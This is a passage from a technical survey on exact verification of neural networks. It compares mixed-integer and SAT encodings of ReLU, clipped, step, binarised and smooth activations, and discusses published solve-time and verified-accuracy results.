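Let tᵢ = wᵢhᵢ be the contribution of input i, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be its smallest and largest values. Then x = b + Σtᵢ, l = b + Σlᵢ and u = b + Σuᵢ. Besides y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and the bounds on the inputs and on a, the tightest encoding has one ceiling for every set I of inputs:

y ≤ b·a + Σ (tᵢ − lᵢ(1 − a)) over i in I + Σ uᵢ·a over i not in I

If the neuron is on (a = 1), the right side is the pre-activation with some contributions raised to their maximum, so it is at least y. If the neuron is off (a = 0), the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms tᵢ − lᵢ. Putting every input in I gives the big-M upper bound y ≤ x − l(1 − a), and leaving I empty gives y ≤ u·a. The big-M encoding omits the constraints for every other choice of I.

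Each input can be in I or out of it, so n inputs give 2ⁿ ceilings, which is 65,536 for 16 inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. Anderson and colleagues prove that none of these ceilings is redundant for an unstable neuron with no zero weights. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes the hull of a neuron with a two-valued output, which, like the ReLU's, has one inequality per subset of inputs.

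In the two-input example, the set containing only h₂ gives y ≤ h₂ − 0.5a. At (1, 0) this becomes y ≤ −0.5a, which together with y ≥ 0 forces both a and y to 0.

A solver can use this family without ever listing it. It starts with the big-M encoding, solves the LP relaxation and then checks each neuron as follows:

1. For each input, compute tᵢ − lᵢ(1 − a) and uᵢ·a from the current solution, and keep the smaller.
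2. Add up the kept values and b·a. This gives the lowest of the 2ⁿ ceilings, because the choice for one input doesn't affect the others.
3. If y is above this ceiling, add the corresponding inequality and solve again. If it isn't, the solution satisfies the whole family.

The check takes time proportional to n. In the example, with a = 0.5 and y = 0.25, the two possible values are 1 and 0.5 for the first input, and 0 and 0.5 for the second. The smaller values add up to 0.5, and b·a is −0.75, so the upper bound on y is −0.25. Since y is 0.25, the solver has found a violated inequality. Inequalities added in this way are called cuts.

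### A copy of the inputs for every neuron

The extended formulation reaches the same tightness with extra variables instead of extra inequalities. It splits the input vector h into an "off" part h⁰ and an "on" part h¹. With L and U as the vectors of input bounds, the constraints are:

- h = h⁰ + h¹
- w·h⁰ + b(1 − a) ≤ 0
- y = w·h¹ + b·a, and y ≥ 0
- L(1 − a) ≤ h⁰ ≤ U(1 − a)
- L·a ≤ h¹ ≤ U·a

When a is 0 or 1, one of the two parts vanishes. When a is fractional, the input is a weighted average of a point where the neuron is off and a point where it is on, which is what a convex hull permits. Eliminating the extra variables one at a time gives the exponential family again, because at each elimination there are two ways to limit that input's contribution.

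The drawback of the extended formulation is that every neuron needs its own copy of all its inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the extended formulation has 89,384 continuous variables, compared with 984 in the big-M encoding.

Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on a digit classifier with 676 ReLUs in a convolutional layer and 16 in a dense layer. They drew 100 test images, picked a wrong class at random for each, and asked how far a pixel change of up to 0.1 could push the network towards that class. The solver, Gurobi 7.5.2, ran on one thread for at most 1,800 seconds per query. They repeated the test on a network with the same layout, trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero:

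| Encoding | Mean time, standard training (s) | Mean time, L1 penalty (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with cuts from the hull | 174 | 9 |
| Extended formulation | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |

The geometric means understate the differences because the time limit caps the slow runs. On the network with standard training, the usual big-M encoding timed out on 79 of the 100 queries and the extended formulation on 19.

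The L1 results are weak evidence for using neurons with fewer inputs, because the share of weights that were exactly zero rose only from 0.3% to 4%, while the share of ReLUs that the bounds proved stable rose from 27.8% to 73.1%. Most of the speedup probably came from the additional stable ReLUs, which don't need binary variables.

A larger network, with two convolutional ReLU layers and 100 dense neurons, was too hard to solve fully, so Anderson and colleagues compared only the bounds available before branching. A bound below zero would prove robustness. Plain big-M gave a bound of 302 in 3 seconds. Hull cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds, and Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 in 613 seconds. The extended formulation's first linear program did not finish within 30 minutes on any query. Hull cuts gave the best tradeoff between tightness and speed, although a bound of 255 is still far too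 high to prove robustness.

### Groups of inputs

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides a neuron's inputs into N groups, treats the weighted sum of each group as one variable, and writes the extended formulation for those N sums. One group gives the big-M relaxation, and one group per input gives the full hull. An intermediate N gives a relaxation between the two. It is equivalent to keeping the 2ᴺ ceilings whose set I is made up of whole groups, but it needs only N extra variables per neuron. Merging two groups always loosens the relaxation.

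If an input with weight 1 shares a group with an input of weight 100, the limit on their sum hardly constrains the first. Tsay and colleagues therefore sort the inputs by weight and split the sorted list into groups of equal size. In their tests, this grouping beat random groups, and badly chosen groups could do worse than plain big-M.

For their verification tests, they trained convolutional networks without any robustness measures and ran Gurobi 9.1 on a desktop processor for up to an hour per query, after bound tightening. CNN1 has convolutional layers with 8 and 16 filters and then 100 dense neurons. CNN2 has twice as many filters. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs. The table shows how many queries out of 100 each encoding settled:

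| Images, network and largest pixel change | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN1, 0.075 | 30 | 52 | 42 |
| MNIST, CNN2, 0.075 | 21 | 36 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN1, 0.010 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN2, 0.010 | 40 | 72 | 35 |

The two-group encoding was also about four to five times as fast as big-M on the queries that were settled with all three encodings. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Tsay and colleagues turned off Gurobi's own cuts for the grouped encodings. Doing the same for big-M helped on some problems and hurt on others.

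Adding more groups soon stops helping. A harder task was to find the worst possible image within a limit on the total pixel change, for a digit network with two dense layers of 100 neurons. Big-M solved 38 of 100 instances, two groups solved 59, five solved 45, ten solved 31 and twenty solved 22. The neurons in the first layer have 784 inputs, so even twenty groups are far from the full hull, yet the extra variables already added more solving time than the tighter encoding saved. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, four groups solved 85 instances, two solved 69 and big-M solved 62, and performance fell again from about seven groups.

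In these experiments, adding the most violated hull cut for each neuron at the start raised big-M's score from 38 to 51 on the digit network but lowered it from 62 to 45 on the CIFAR-10 network. The sevenfold speedup that Anderson and colleagues measured therefore does not hold in general.

All these times were measured with older solvers. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, estimate that MILP solvers have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and faster hardware combined. Current solvers would settle more of the queries, and the best number of groups may have changed. The trade-off between tightness and size remains, because the solver still has to process the extra variables at every node of the search.

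### Several neurons at once

Even the full hull of each neuron does not capture how outputs in the same layer are related through shared inputs. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons have pre-activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. At h₁ = h₂ = 0, each neuron's own hull allows an output of 1, so the two outputs can add up to 2. The sum of the true outputs never exceeds 1 + h₁, and adding this joint inequality lowers the bound on the sum at that point to 1. A multi-neuron relaxation consists of such inequalities over several neurons.

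There are too many groups of neurons to treat them all, so recent work looks for the few that matter. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) selects only two or three unstable neurons from one layer at a time, using a score adapted from verifiers' branching rules. To bound a combination of their outputs, the method computes a bound for each on/off case of the selected neurons and keeps the weakest, which is valid in every case. Linear programs then use these joint inequalities to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. The method stops at three neurons because three require 20 joint inequalities and four would require 72.

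Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou, an established verifier, and ran 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou settled 202 queries with its usual single-neuron bounds, 301 with joint bounds for the selected neurons and only 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. The gain was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the three methods settled 33, 98 and 0 queries, respectively. On one network with multiplications and a softmax, joint bounds for nearly all neurons did better than the selective method, settling all 36 queries against 29.

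The result is good evidence that a little joint reasoning before the search can save more time than it takes. It is less clear whether this would help the fastest verifiers, because the comparison covered only versions of Marabou. Most of the networks also used leaky ReLUs, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) gives exact hulls for single neurons and pairs of neurons in one-layer networks with very limited sharing of inputs. If the bounds on a neuron's pre-activation vary with a shared input t between −1 and 1, the neuron's hull consists of all averages of the triangles at t = −1 and t = 1. Ordinary dense layers are far from such limited sharing, because every neuron in them shares every input.

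No fixed relaxation of this kind is enough for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove this even for a relaxation that takes the exact joint hull of every layer. In their example, a first layer with two neurons can output (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |y₁ − 1| + |y₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex relaxation of the first layer must include (1, 1), the midpoint of the two reachable outputs, so the best lower bound it can give is 0. Increasing the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. The problem remains even when any fixed number of consecutive layers are treated jointly.

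Branching removes this looseness, and so can rewriting the network. Mao and colleagues show that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the layer-by-layer hull bounds exactly. Their construction uses the exact output bounds, which the verifier is trying to find, so it is not yet practical. Rewriting can't always make single-neuron triangle bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that these bounds can be exact for convex piecewise-linear functions of one input, but not for the maximum of two inputs, whichever ReLU network computes it.

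### Dense layers and small filters

A neuron in a dense layer takes every output of the previous layer, while a neuron in a convolutional layer takes only a small patch of them. On a 28 × 28 image, a dense neuron has 784 inputs and a neuron with a 4 × 4 filter has 16. The difference shrinks deeper in the network, because a filter normally covers all the channels of the previous layer. In the larger network of Anderson and colleagues, the neurons have 16 inputs in the first convolutional layer, 256 in the second and 800 in the dense layer. To keep the number of inputs low, a designer therefore has to limit channels as well as filter size, or remove individual weights through sparse training.

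Having few inputs per neuron mainly makes a tight encoding smaller. With 16 inputs, the full hull needs either 16 extra variables per neuron or 65,536 inequalities. With 784 inputs, it needs either 784 variables or about 10²³⁶ inequalities. Having few inputs doesn't by itself make the big-M encoding tight, because the gap depends on R and already appears with two inputs. In the smaller network of Anderson and colleagues, 676 of the 692 ReLUs had only 16 inputs, and hull cuts still made a sevenfold difference.

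*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) explores a more radical design that replaces weighted sums with logic gates on true/false values. The network can then be written gate by gate as a logical formula and passed to a solver, with no pre-activations to bound or relax.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of inputs per neuron. The L1 comparison also changed the training and the number of stable neurons, and the dense and convolutional networks of Tsay and colleagues differ in their number of neurons and in the perturbations tested. Small filters also tend to require more neurons: the first convolutional layer in Anderson's smaller network has 676, while each dense layer in Tsay's networks has at most 100. A fair test would vary the inputs per neuron while holding accuracy, the number of unstable neurons and the size of R roughly constant. Without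 such a test, the preference for small filters is based more on the algebra of the encodings than on measured solve times.

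## Piecewise-linear and step activations compared

Most exact verifiers were built around the ReLU, but any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces has an exact encoding, with binary variables that indicate which piece a neuron is on. More pieces can mean more cases for a search to consider, and the function's shape determines how loose the relaxation is before the search begins.

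Five alternatives to the ReLU are common. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant γ, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to 0. The absolute value flips the sign of negative pre-activations. The clipped ReLU caps the ReLU's output at a constant c, and ReLU6 is the case c = 6. Hard tanh, which equals x between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that range, is a shifted clipped ReLU. A maxout neuron computes d separate weighted sums and outputs the largest. The step function outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise.

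| Activation | Output | Pieces | Binary variables per unstable neuron | Corners of the convex hull for l ≤ x ≤ u | When bounds fix the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 2 | 1 | Triangle: (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, u) | y = 0 or y = x |
| Leaky ReLU | max(γx, x) | 2 | 1 | Triangle: (l, γl), (0, 0), (u, u) | y = γx or y = x |
| Absolute value | max(−x, x) | 2 | 1 | Triangle: (l, −l), (0, 0), (u, u) | y = −x or y = x |
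| Clipped ReLU | min(c, max(0, x)) | 3 | 2, or 1 if the bounds rule out one piece | Trapezoid: (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, c), (c, c) | y = 0, y = x or y = c |
| Maxout | Largest of d weighted sums | d | d, exactly one of which is 1 | No fixed shape; dⁿ upper limits for n inputs | y = the sum that is always largest |
| Step | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1, the output itself | Trapezoid: (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, 1), (0, 1) | y = 0 or y = 1 |

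The ReLU, the leaky ReLU and the absolute value are all max(γx, x), with γ equal to 0, a small positive number and −1. One encoding covers them:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ γx
- y ≤ x − (1 − γ)l(1 − a)
- y ≤ γx + (1 − γ)u·a
- a ∈ {0, 1}

Anderson and colleagues give these lines for the leaky ReLU, and the algebra works for any γ below 1. The largest error of the relaxation is −(1 − γ)lu/(u − l), which is 1 − γ times the error for a ReLU. For l = −1 and u = 3, the error is 0.75 for the ReLU, about 0.74 for a leaky ReLU with γ = 0.01, and 1.5 for the absolute value. A leaky ReLU is therefore no harder to encode than a ReLU, and its relaxation is very slightly tighter. Its drawback is that a neuron that is always off still passes γx to the next layer, whereas with a ReLU it outputs a constant 0 and drops out of the next layer's sums.

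A solver doesn't have to use the hull. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues point out in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) that the early verifier Reluplex replaced the sloping edge of the ReLU triangle with the flat limit y ≤ u. At x = 0 in the same example, this allows outputs up to 3 instead of 0.75.

For maxout, the constants should bound the difference between two sums, not each sum separately. Suppose the sums are 5h and 4h + 2, with h between 0 and 10. The second exceeds the first by at most 2, but subtracting the lowest value of the first from the highest value of the second gives 42. Anderson and colleagues bound the difference and note that an earlier encoding bounded the sums separately. The full hull grows faster with the number of inputs than the ReLU's. Three sums of 16 inputs need 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, upper limits, compared with 65,536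 for a ReLU. Once the weights are sorted, a solver can still find the most violated limit in time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of sums.

Relaxation is least accurate for the step function because the function jumps. If a ReLU's pre-activation lies between −0.001 and 0.001, its relaxation error is at most 0.0005. For a step neuron with the same bounds, the relaxation still allows any output from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes shrinks the relaxation error of every continuous activation, but for step activations it only reduces the number of neurons whose pre-activation range contains the jump.

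### The clipped ReLU and its third case

The clipped ReLU needs two binary variables, a₁ for "above zero" and a₂ for "above the cap". Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, write it as follows:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ c·a₁
- y ≤ u·a₁
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a₁)
- y ≥ c·a₂
- y ≥ x − (u − c)a₂
- a₁ ≥ a₂
- a₁, a₂ ∈ {0, 1}

If a₁ and a₂ are both 0, the second line forces y = 0 and the sixth forces x ≤ 0. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the fourth and sixth lines give y = x, and the first two keep x between 0 and c. If both are 1, the second and fifth lines give y = c, and the fourth forces x ≥ c. The line a₁ ≥ a₂ excludes the meaningless combination a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1. The third line matters only when u is below c, and the neuron is then an ordinary ReLU, so a₂ can be dropped.

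Letting a₁ and a₂ take fractional values and eliminating them gives exactly the trapezoid in the table, so the encoding is as tight as possible in x and y alone. If the software only accepts ReLUs, a modeller could instead write the clipped ReLU as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c), which also needs two binary variables but is looser. For example, with l = −2, u = 6 and c = 2, the true output at x = 2 is 2. The direct encoding allows outputs from 0.67 to 2, while the difference of two ReLUs allows outputs from 0 to 3, including values above the cap.

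Clipping is useful because it stops bounds from growing with depth. Suppose each layer has 50 neurons with no biases, and each neuron has 25 weights of 0.2 and 25 of −0.2. If one layer's outputs lie between 0 and s, interval arithmetic bounds the next layer's pre-activations between −5s and 5s. With ReLUs, the upper bound on the outputs therefore grows fivefold at each layer, or almost ten-million-fold over ten layers. If outputs are capped at 2, the pre-activations stay between −10 and 10 at any depth.

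Capped activation functions give the next layer finite bounds even when their own inputs are unbounded. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) derives the tightest relaxations for infinite ranges. If x can be any number, the relaxation of hard tanh is the strip between its lowest and highest output, whereas a ReLU's output has no upper bound. This result is theoretical, since the paper's software doesn't support unbounded input sets and the clipped encoding above still needs a finite l and u in the first layer.

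In exchange, the search must handle a third case. Fifty unstable ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10¹⁵, while fifty clipped ReLUs that can reach all three pieces have 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³. The relaxation also adds error in a new direction, because a ReLU's triangle allows outputs above the true value but never below it, whereas the trapezoid allows both.

### Clipping in 1,080 trained networks

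Plate and colleagues measured this trade-off. They trained networks to imitate three standard test functions of two variables, Peaks, Ackley and Himmelblau, each of which has several hills and valleys. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, with ReLUs that were unclipped, clipped at 2 or clipped at 5, and six strengths of L1 penalty (including none). They trained a network for every combination, 1,080 in total, and gave the solver Gurobi 11.0.1 up to 300 seconds per network to find the input that minimises the network's output.

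The table compares clipped networks with otherwise identical ReLU networks. The ratios are geometric means, and the time ratio covers only instances that the solver finished for both networks.

| Cap | Solved, clipped against ReLU (of 720) | Range u − l, ratio | Stable neurons | Linear regions, ratio | Time, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 609 against 608 | 0.415 | +2.9 points | 1.094 | 0.931 |
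| 5 | 606 against 608 | 0.560 | +1.1 points | 1.055 | 0.974 |

There are 360 networks for each cap, so the 720 instances are probably each network solved with two ways of computing its bounds.

Clipping at 2 more than halved the ranges, but it saved only 7% of the time and let the solver finish one more instance. Plate and colleagues attribute this to the second binary variable and the slightly larger number of linear regions, which offset the benefit of smaller constants. Their results for bound tightening, which adds no binary variables, support this explanation. Tightening narrowed the ranges less, to 0.541 of their original size, but cut solving time to 0.570 of the original. It also helped less in clipped networks, where it noticeably improved the bounds only in the first few layers.

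The task was to minimise the output of small surrogate networks (approximations of a function that is harder to evaluate) over their whole input range, not to prove that an image classifier is robust. In the tiny box around an image, many neurons are already stable and fewer would reach a cap, so clipping might have both smaller benefits and smaller drawbacks there, but this is a guess that the study doesn't test. On the available evidence, clipping is a reasonable choice if a designer wants it for other reasons, but it does not make exact verification much faster.

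### Binarised networks as counting problems

In a binarised network, every hidden neuron uses a step activation with two possible outputs, and every weight is 1 or −1. These networks suit small embedded devices because each weight takes one bit to store and multiplication reduces to simple bit operations. Their two-valued hidden layers also help with verification, because the whole network can be written as a Boolean formula.

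Suppose a neuron has five inputs, each 1 or −1, with weights 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.4. It is on when the weighted sum plus the bias is at least zero. Each input that has the same sign as its weight adds 1 to the sum, and each other input subtracts 1. If m inputs match their weights, the sum is 2m − 5, so the neuron is on when 2m − 5 ≥ −0.4, or m ≥ 2.3. Since m is a whole number, the neuron is on exactly when at least three inputs match. A constraint that ties a yes-or-no output to such a count is called a reified cardinality constraint.

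*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) derives this encoding from a mixed-integer one. Binarised networks usually apply batch normalisation between the weighted sum and the step, rescaling and shifting the sum with constants learned in training. These constants only move the step's threshold and, if the scale is negative, turn "at least" into "at most". Because the weighted sum is always a whole number, the threshold can be rounded up for "at least" or down for "at most" without changing the result, and the final encoding has no real-valued variables.

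The last step is to translate the count into clauses for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The encoding adds helper variables r(i, j), each meaning "at least j of the first i inputs agree". r(i, j) is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if input i agrees and r(i − 1, j − 1) is true. The neuron's output is r(n, D), where n is the number of inputs and D is the threshold. The encoding needs roughly n × D helper variables, so a neuron with 500 inputs and a threshold of 250 needs about 125,000.

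Logic-based solving suits these networks better than linear relaxation. In tests on 200 images of handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 3 grey levels, the SAT solver settled 187 queries, while an integer programming solver working on the same counts settled 148. When the digits had photographs as backgrounds, the SAT solver settled 107 and the integer programming solver 67. A variant that searched the first block of layers separately from the rest, and excluded whole groups of intermediate values once one of them failed, settled 119 queries on the images with photographic backgrounds.

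The step activation gives the integer programs loose relaxations. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* attributes the large gap between the relaxation and the true answer to the big-M constraints. For example, if the relaxation sets each of a neuron's inputs halfway between its two values, the weighted sum is 0, and a neuron whose threshold is also near 0 can output almost anything between off and on. After one or two such layers, the relaxation retains little information about the input.

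### Fewer weights, lower thresholds

The first SAT encodings had millions of variables and clauses even for modest networks. In *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified two causes in the design of the individual neuron. The first is that every weight is either 1 or −1, so each neuron counts over all its inputs. To address this, they also allow weights of 0, setting a weight to 0 during training when its underlying real value is close to zero.

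The solver can also infer little from a count whose result is not yet fixed. Suppose a neuron is on exactly when at least two of three conditions hold, and the first is false. If the neuron is fixed as on, the solver can infer that the other two conditions are true. Otherwise it can infer nothing and has to try a value. Narodytska and colleagues therefore added a training term that rewards neurons whose lower and upper bounds have the same sign, an idea taken from work on stable ReLUs. The output of such a neuron is fixed, so the formula no longer needs the equivalence between the output and the count.

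They trained networks with four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons on three image sets: MNIST digits, pictures of clothing, and digits on photographic backgrounds. The figures for the digits were:

| Training | Non-zero weights | Test accuracy | Variables in the formula | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 and −1 only | 623,000 | 96.5% | Not solved | Not solved |
| Zeros allowed | 32,000 | 96.4% | 63,000 | 224,000 |
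| Zeros and stable neurons | 32,000 | 95.9% | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| Zeros and an L1 penalty | 20,000 | 96.0% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Zeros, L1 penalty and stable neurons | 20,000 | 95.2% | 11,000 | 33,000 |

The formula sizes are averages for pixel changes of up to 5. Most attempts on the original networks ran out of memory or time. When weights could be zero, the SAT solver finished at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting tested. Accuracy on the other two image sets also rose when zeros were allowed, from 82.1% to 84.1% for clothing and from 74.3% to 78.2% for digits on photographs.

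Training for stable neurons fixed about 40% of the neurons on average and made the solver three to six times faster, but it could also make the networks easier to fool. With pixel changes of up to 5, the solver found successful attacks on 13 of 100 digit images for the network with zeros and an L1 penalty, and on 43 when that network was also trained for stable neurons.

Narodytska and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, weight patterns that would let neurons in a layer share parts of their counts and a search that moves through the layers in order. The formula can also be used to count violations. On average, for about 80% of the images with at least one allowed change that fools the network, they could estimate the fraction of such changes among all allowed changes within 600 seconds. They knew of no efficient way to do this with mixed-integer programming tools.

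### Speed and accuracy

Jia and Rinard (2020) achieved the fastest results on binarised networks in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, where they changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps a running tally of true and false inputs for each neuron and draws conclusions directly from the tally instead of translating counts into clauses. This made it more than a hundred times faster than an unmodified SAT solver.

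They found that the usual way of allowing zero weights during training puts the zeros in the wrong places. In a small convolutional network for digits, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of those in the first convolutional layer were. Convolutional layers reuse their weights across the image, so each remaining nonzero weight appears in many constraints. Their alternative trains a separate on/off mask for the weights, which raised the share of zeros in the first layer to 91%. Total sparsity rose only from 81% to 84%, and accuracy fell slightly from 97.59% to 97.35%, but the mean solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

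They also penalised high thresholds. A neuron is hardest to predict when its threshold is half its number of inputs, whereas a threshold of 3 lets the solver settle the output after finding a few true inputs. On a larger digit network, the strongest penalty reduced the mean threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. With the same penalty on CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell much further, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

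Step activations also make robust training harder. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient methods have to substitute the slope of a smoother function. With a common substitute, a standard gradient attack left 22.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified, but exact verification showed that only 11.1% were robust. The attack missed adversarial examples because its gradients were poor. After Jia and Rinard adapted the substitute during training and added counterexamples found by the verifier, 26.4% of images were correctly classified under attack and 22.6% were verified as robust.

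The next table compares their results with published figures from a MILP verifier on ReLU networks with the same layouts. Each cell lists the binarised network first. Times include building the formula or program.

| Images and largest pixel change | Layout | Mean time (s) | Verified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 / 5.47 | 89.3% / 94.3% | 97.4% / 98.7% |
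| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 0.112 / 157 | 91.7% / 95.6% | 97.5% / 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 / 7.12 | 66.4% / 80.7% | 94.3% / 97.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 0.118 / 204 | 77.6% / 59.6% | 96.4% / 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 / 66.1 | 26.1% / 45.9% | 46.6% / 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 0.175 / 366 | 30.5% / 41.4% | 47.4% / 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 / 60.7 | 18.9% / 20.3% | 37.8% / 40.5% |
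| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 0.178 / 422 | 22.6% / 19.8% | 35.0% / 42.8% |

The binarised networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify, and none of their queries timed out. Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracy comparable in most cases, which seems generous. The binarised networks had lower verified accuracy in six of the eight rows, by 20 percentage points in one. In the two rows where they had higher verified accuracy, the ReLU verifier had timed out on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images. If all those images were robust, the ReLU networks would have higher verified accuracy in those rows too, at 83.7% and 25.2%.

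The speed comparison also needs care. Most of the ReLU time went into computing bounds for each image (156.7 of 157 seconds in the second row). The figures also predate today's GPU verifiers, which would probably narrow the gap. Jia and Rinard also round the input pixels, and for their robust networks the rounding step is twice the permitted change. An attacker can then move a pixel by at most one step, so the solver has very few values to consider. A ReLU network could use the same rounding.

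Proofs about binarised networks avoid the mismatch between real and floating-point arithmetic that affects other exact verifiers, because counting true inputs introduces no rounding error. Logical formulas also make some unusual queries easy to state. For example, Jia and Rinard verified a pair of digit classifiers that rejects an image unless both agree. Attacks with pixel changes of up to 0.3 succeeded on 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better of the two networks alone. The solver needed 0.003 seconds per image.

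### Developments since 2020

Integer programming has become somewhat more competitive again. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* describes a method that works forward from the input, one layer at a time, to find facts such as which neurons can never change state. Finding each fact requires solving a small integer program for a single layer, without big-M constraints. These facts then tighten the integer program for the whole network. The method verifies networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer programs could handle in limited time. Integer programs are also easy to adapt to a limit on the total change over all pixels, whereas most SAT encodings of robustness assume a separate limit for each pixel.

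Some queries may be easy because of their structure. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies images partly covered by a patch of colour. Under one restriction, the network's output changes only at certain colours and stays constant between them, so an algorithm can check robustness in polynomial time.

MiniSatCS is fast because it handles counts directly. However, the standard format in which SAT solvers record proofs that no solution exists does not cover these counts, so another program could not check its results. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) combines direct handling of counts with proofs that a separate checker can confirm. At the time, no fully verified checker existed for verifiers of ordinary networks.

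## Smooth activations such as sigmoid, tanh and GELU

Many networks use curved activation functions instead of ones made of straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, and tanh is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner.

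No MILP can represent sigmoid, tanh or GELU exactly. Fixing every binary variable at 0 or 1 leaves only linear constraints, and the pairs (x, y) that satisfy them form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The graph of tanh contains no straight segment, so a convex set that stays on the graph can only be a single point. A MILP with k binary variables has at most 2ᵏ such sets, so with 20 binary variables it could match tanh at about a million points at most.

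### Approximations and nonlinear solvers

One option is to replace the curve with straight pieces and prove a bound on the error. If the pieces connect points on the tanh curve that are h apart, the error is at most 0.77h²/8, where 0.77 is the largest absolute value of tanh's second derivative. Pieces of width 0.1 keep the error below 0.001, but covering the range from −4 to 4 takes 80 of them, compared with two for a ReLU. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many pieces. Varying the widths could reduce the number needed, because tanh is nearly flat at both ends and wider pieces suffice there.

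The encoding has to include the approximation error. If p approximates the activation to within 0.001, the constraint should be p(x) − 0.001 ≤ y ≤ p(x) + 0.001 instead of y = p(x). The true network then satisfies every constraint, so if the solver finds no violation, the property holds. A violation may be an artefact of the approximation, so the verifier has to run the real network on that input. If the real output satisfies the property, the verifier needs an approximation with more pieces.

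A modeller could also verify the approximating network and account for the error afterwards. The proof then holds for the real network only if its margin exceeds the error that reaches the output. This error can grow with each layer. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 5. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so an error of 0.001 per neuron can grow to 0.006 after two layers, 0.031 after three and 0.156 after four.

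Mixed-integer nonlinear programming keeps the equation y = tanh(x) as a constraint. The solver encloses the curve in a convex relaxation, solves the relaxed problem, and splits the range of x where the relaxation is too loose. It stops when the upper and lower bounds agree to within a tolerance such as one millionth, so the answer is exact only up to that tolerance.

Verifiers based on linear bound propagation work similarly, but each step takes much less computation. They enclose each activation between two straight lines over its current range and split the range if the resulting bound is too weak.

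### Two lines around tanh

Take a tanh neuron whose pre-activation x lies between −1 and 1. The tightest pair of lines is approximately

0.816x − 0.055 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.816x + 0.055

The upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near x = 0.46, and the lower line is its mirror image. The vertical gap between the two lines is 0.109.

Splitting the range at 0 narrows the gap by a quarter, to 0.082. Between 0 and 1 the curve bends only one way, so the line connecting its ends, about 0.762x, is a lower bound, and the parallel line that touches the curve from above, about 0.762x + 0.082, is an upper bound. The left half is the same by symmetry. Splitting the right half again at 0.5 narrows the gap much more, to 0.014 between 0 and 0.5 and 0.023 between 0.5 and 1. From there, each halving of the range cuts the gap to about a quarter, because the gap shrinks with the square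 of the width.

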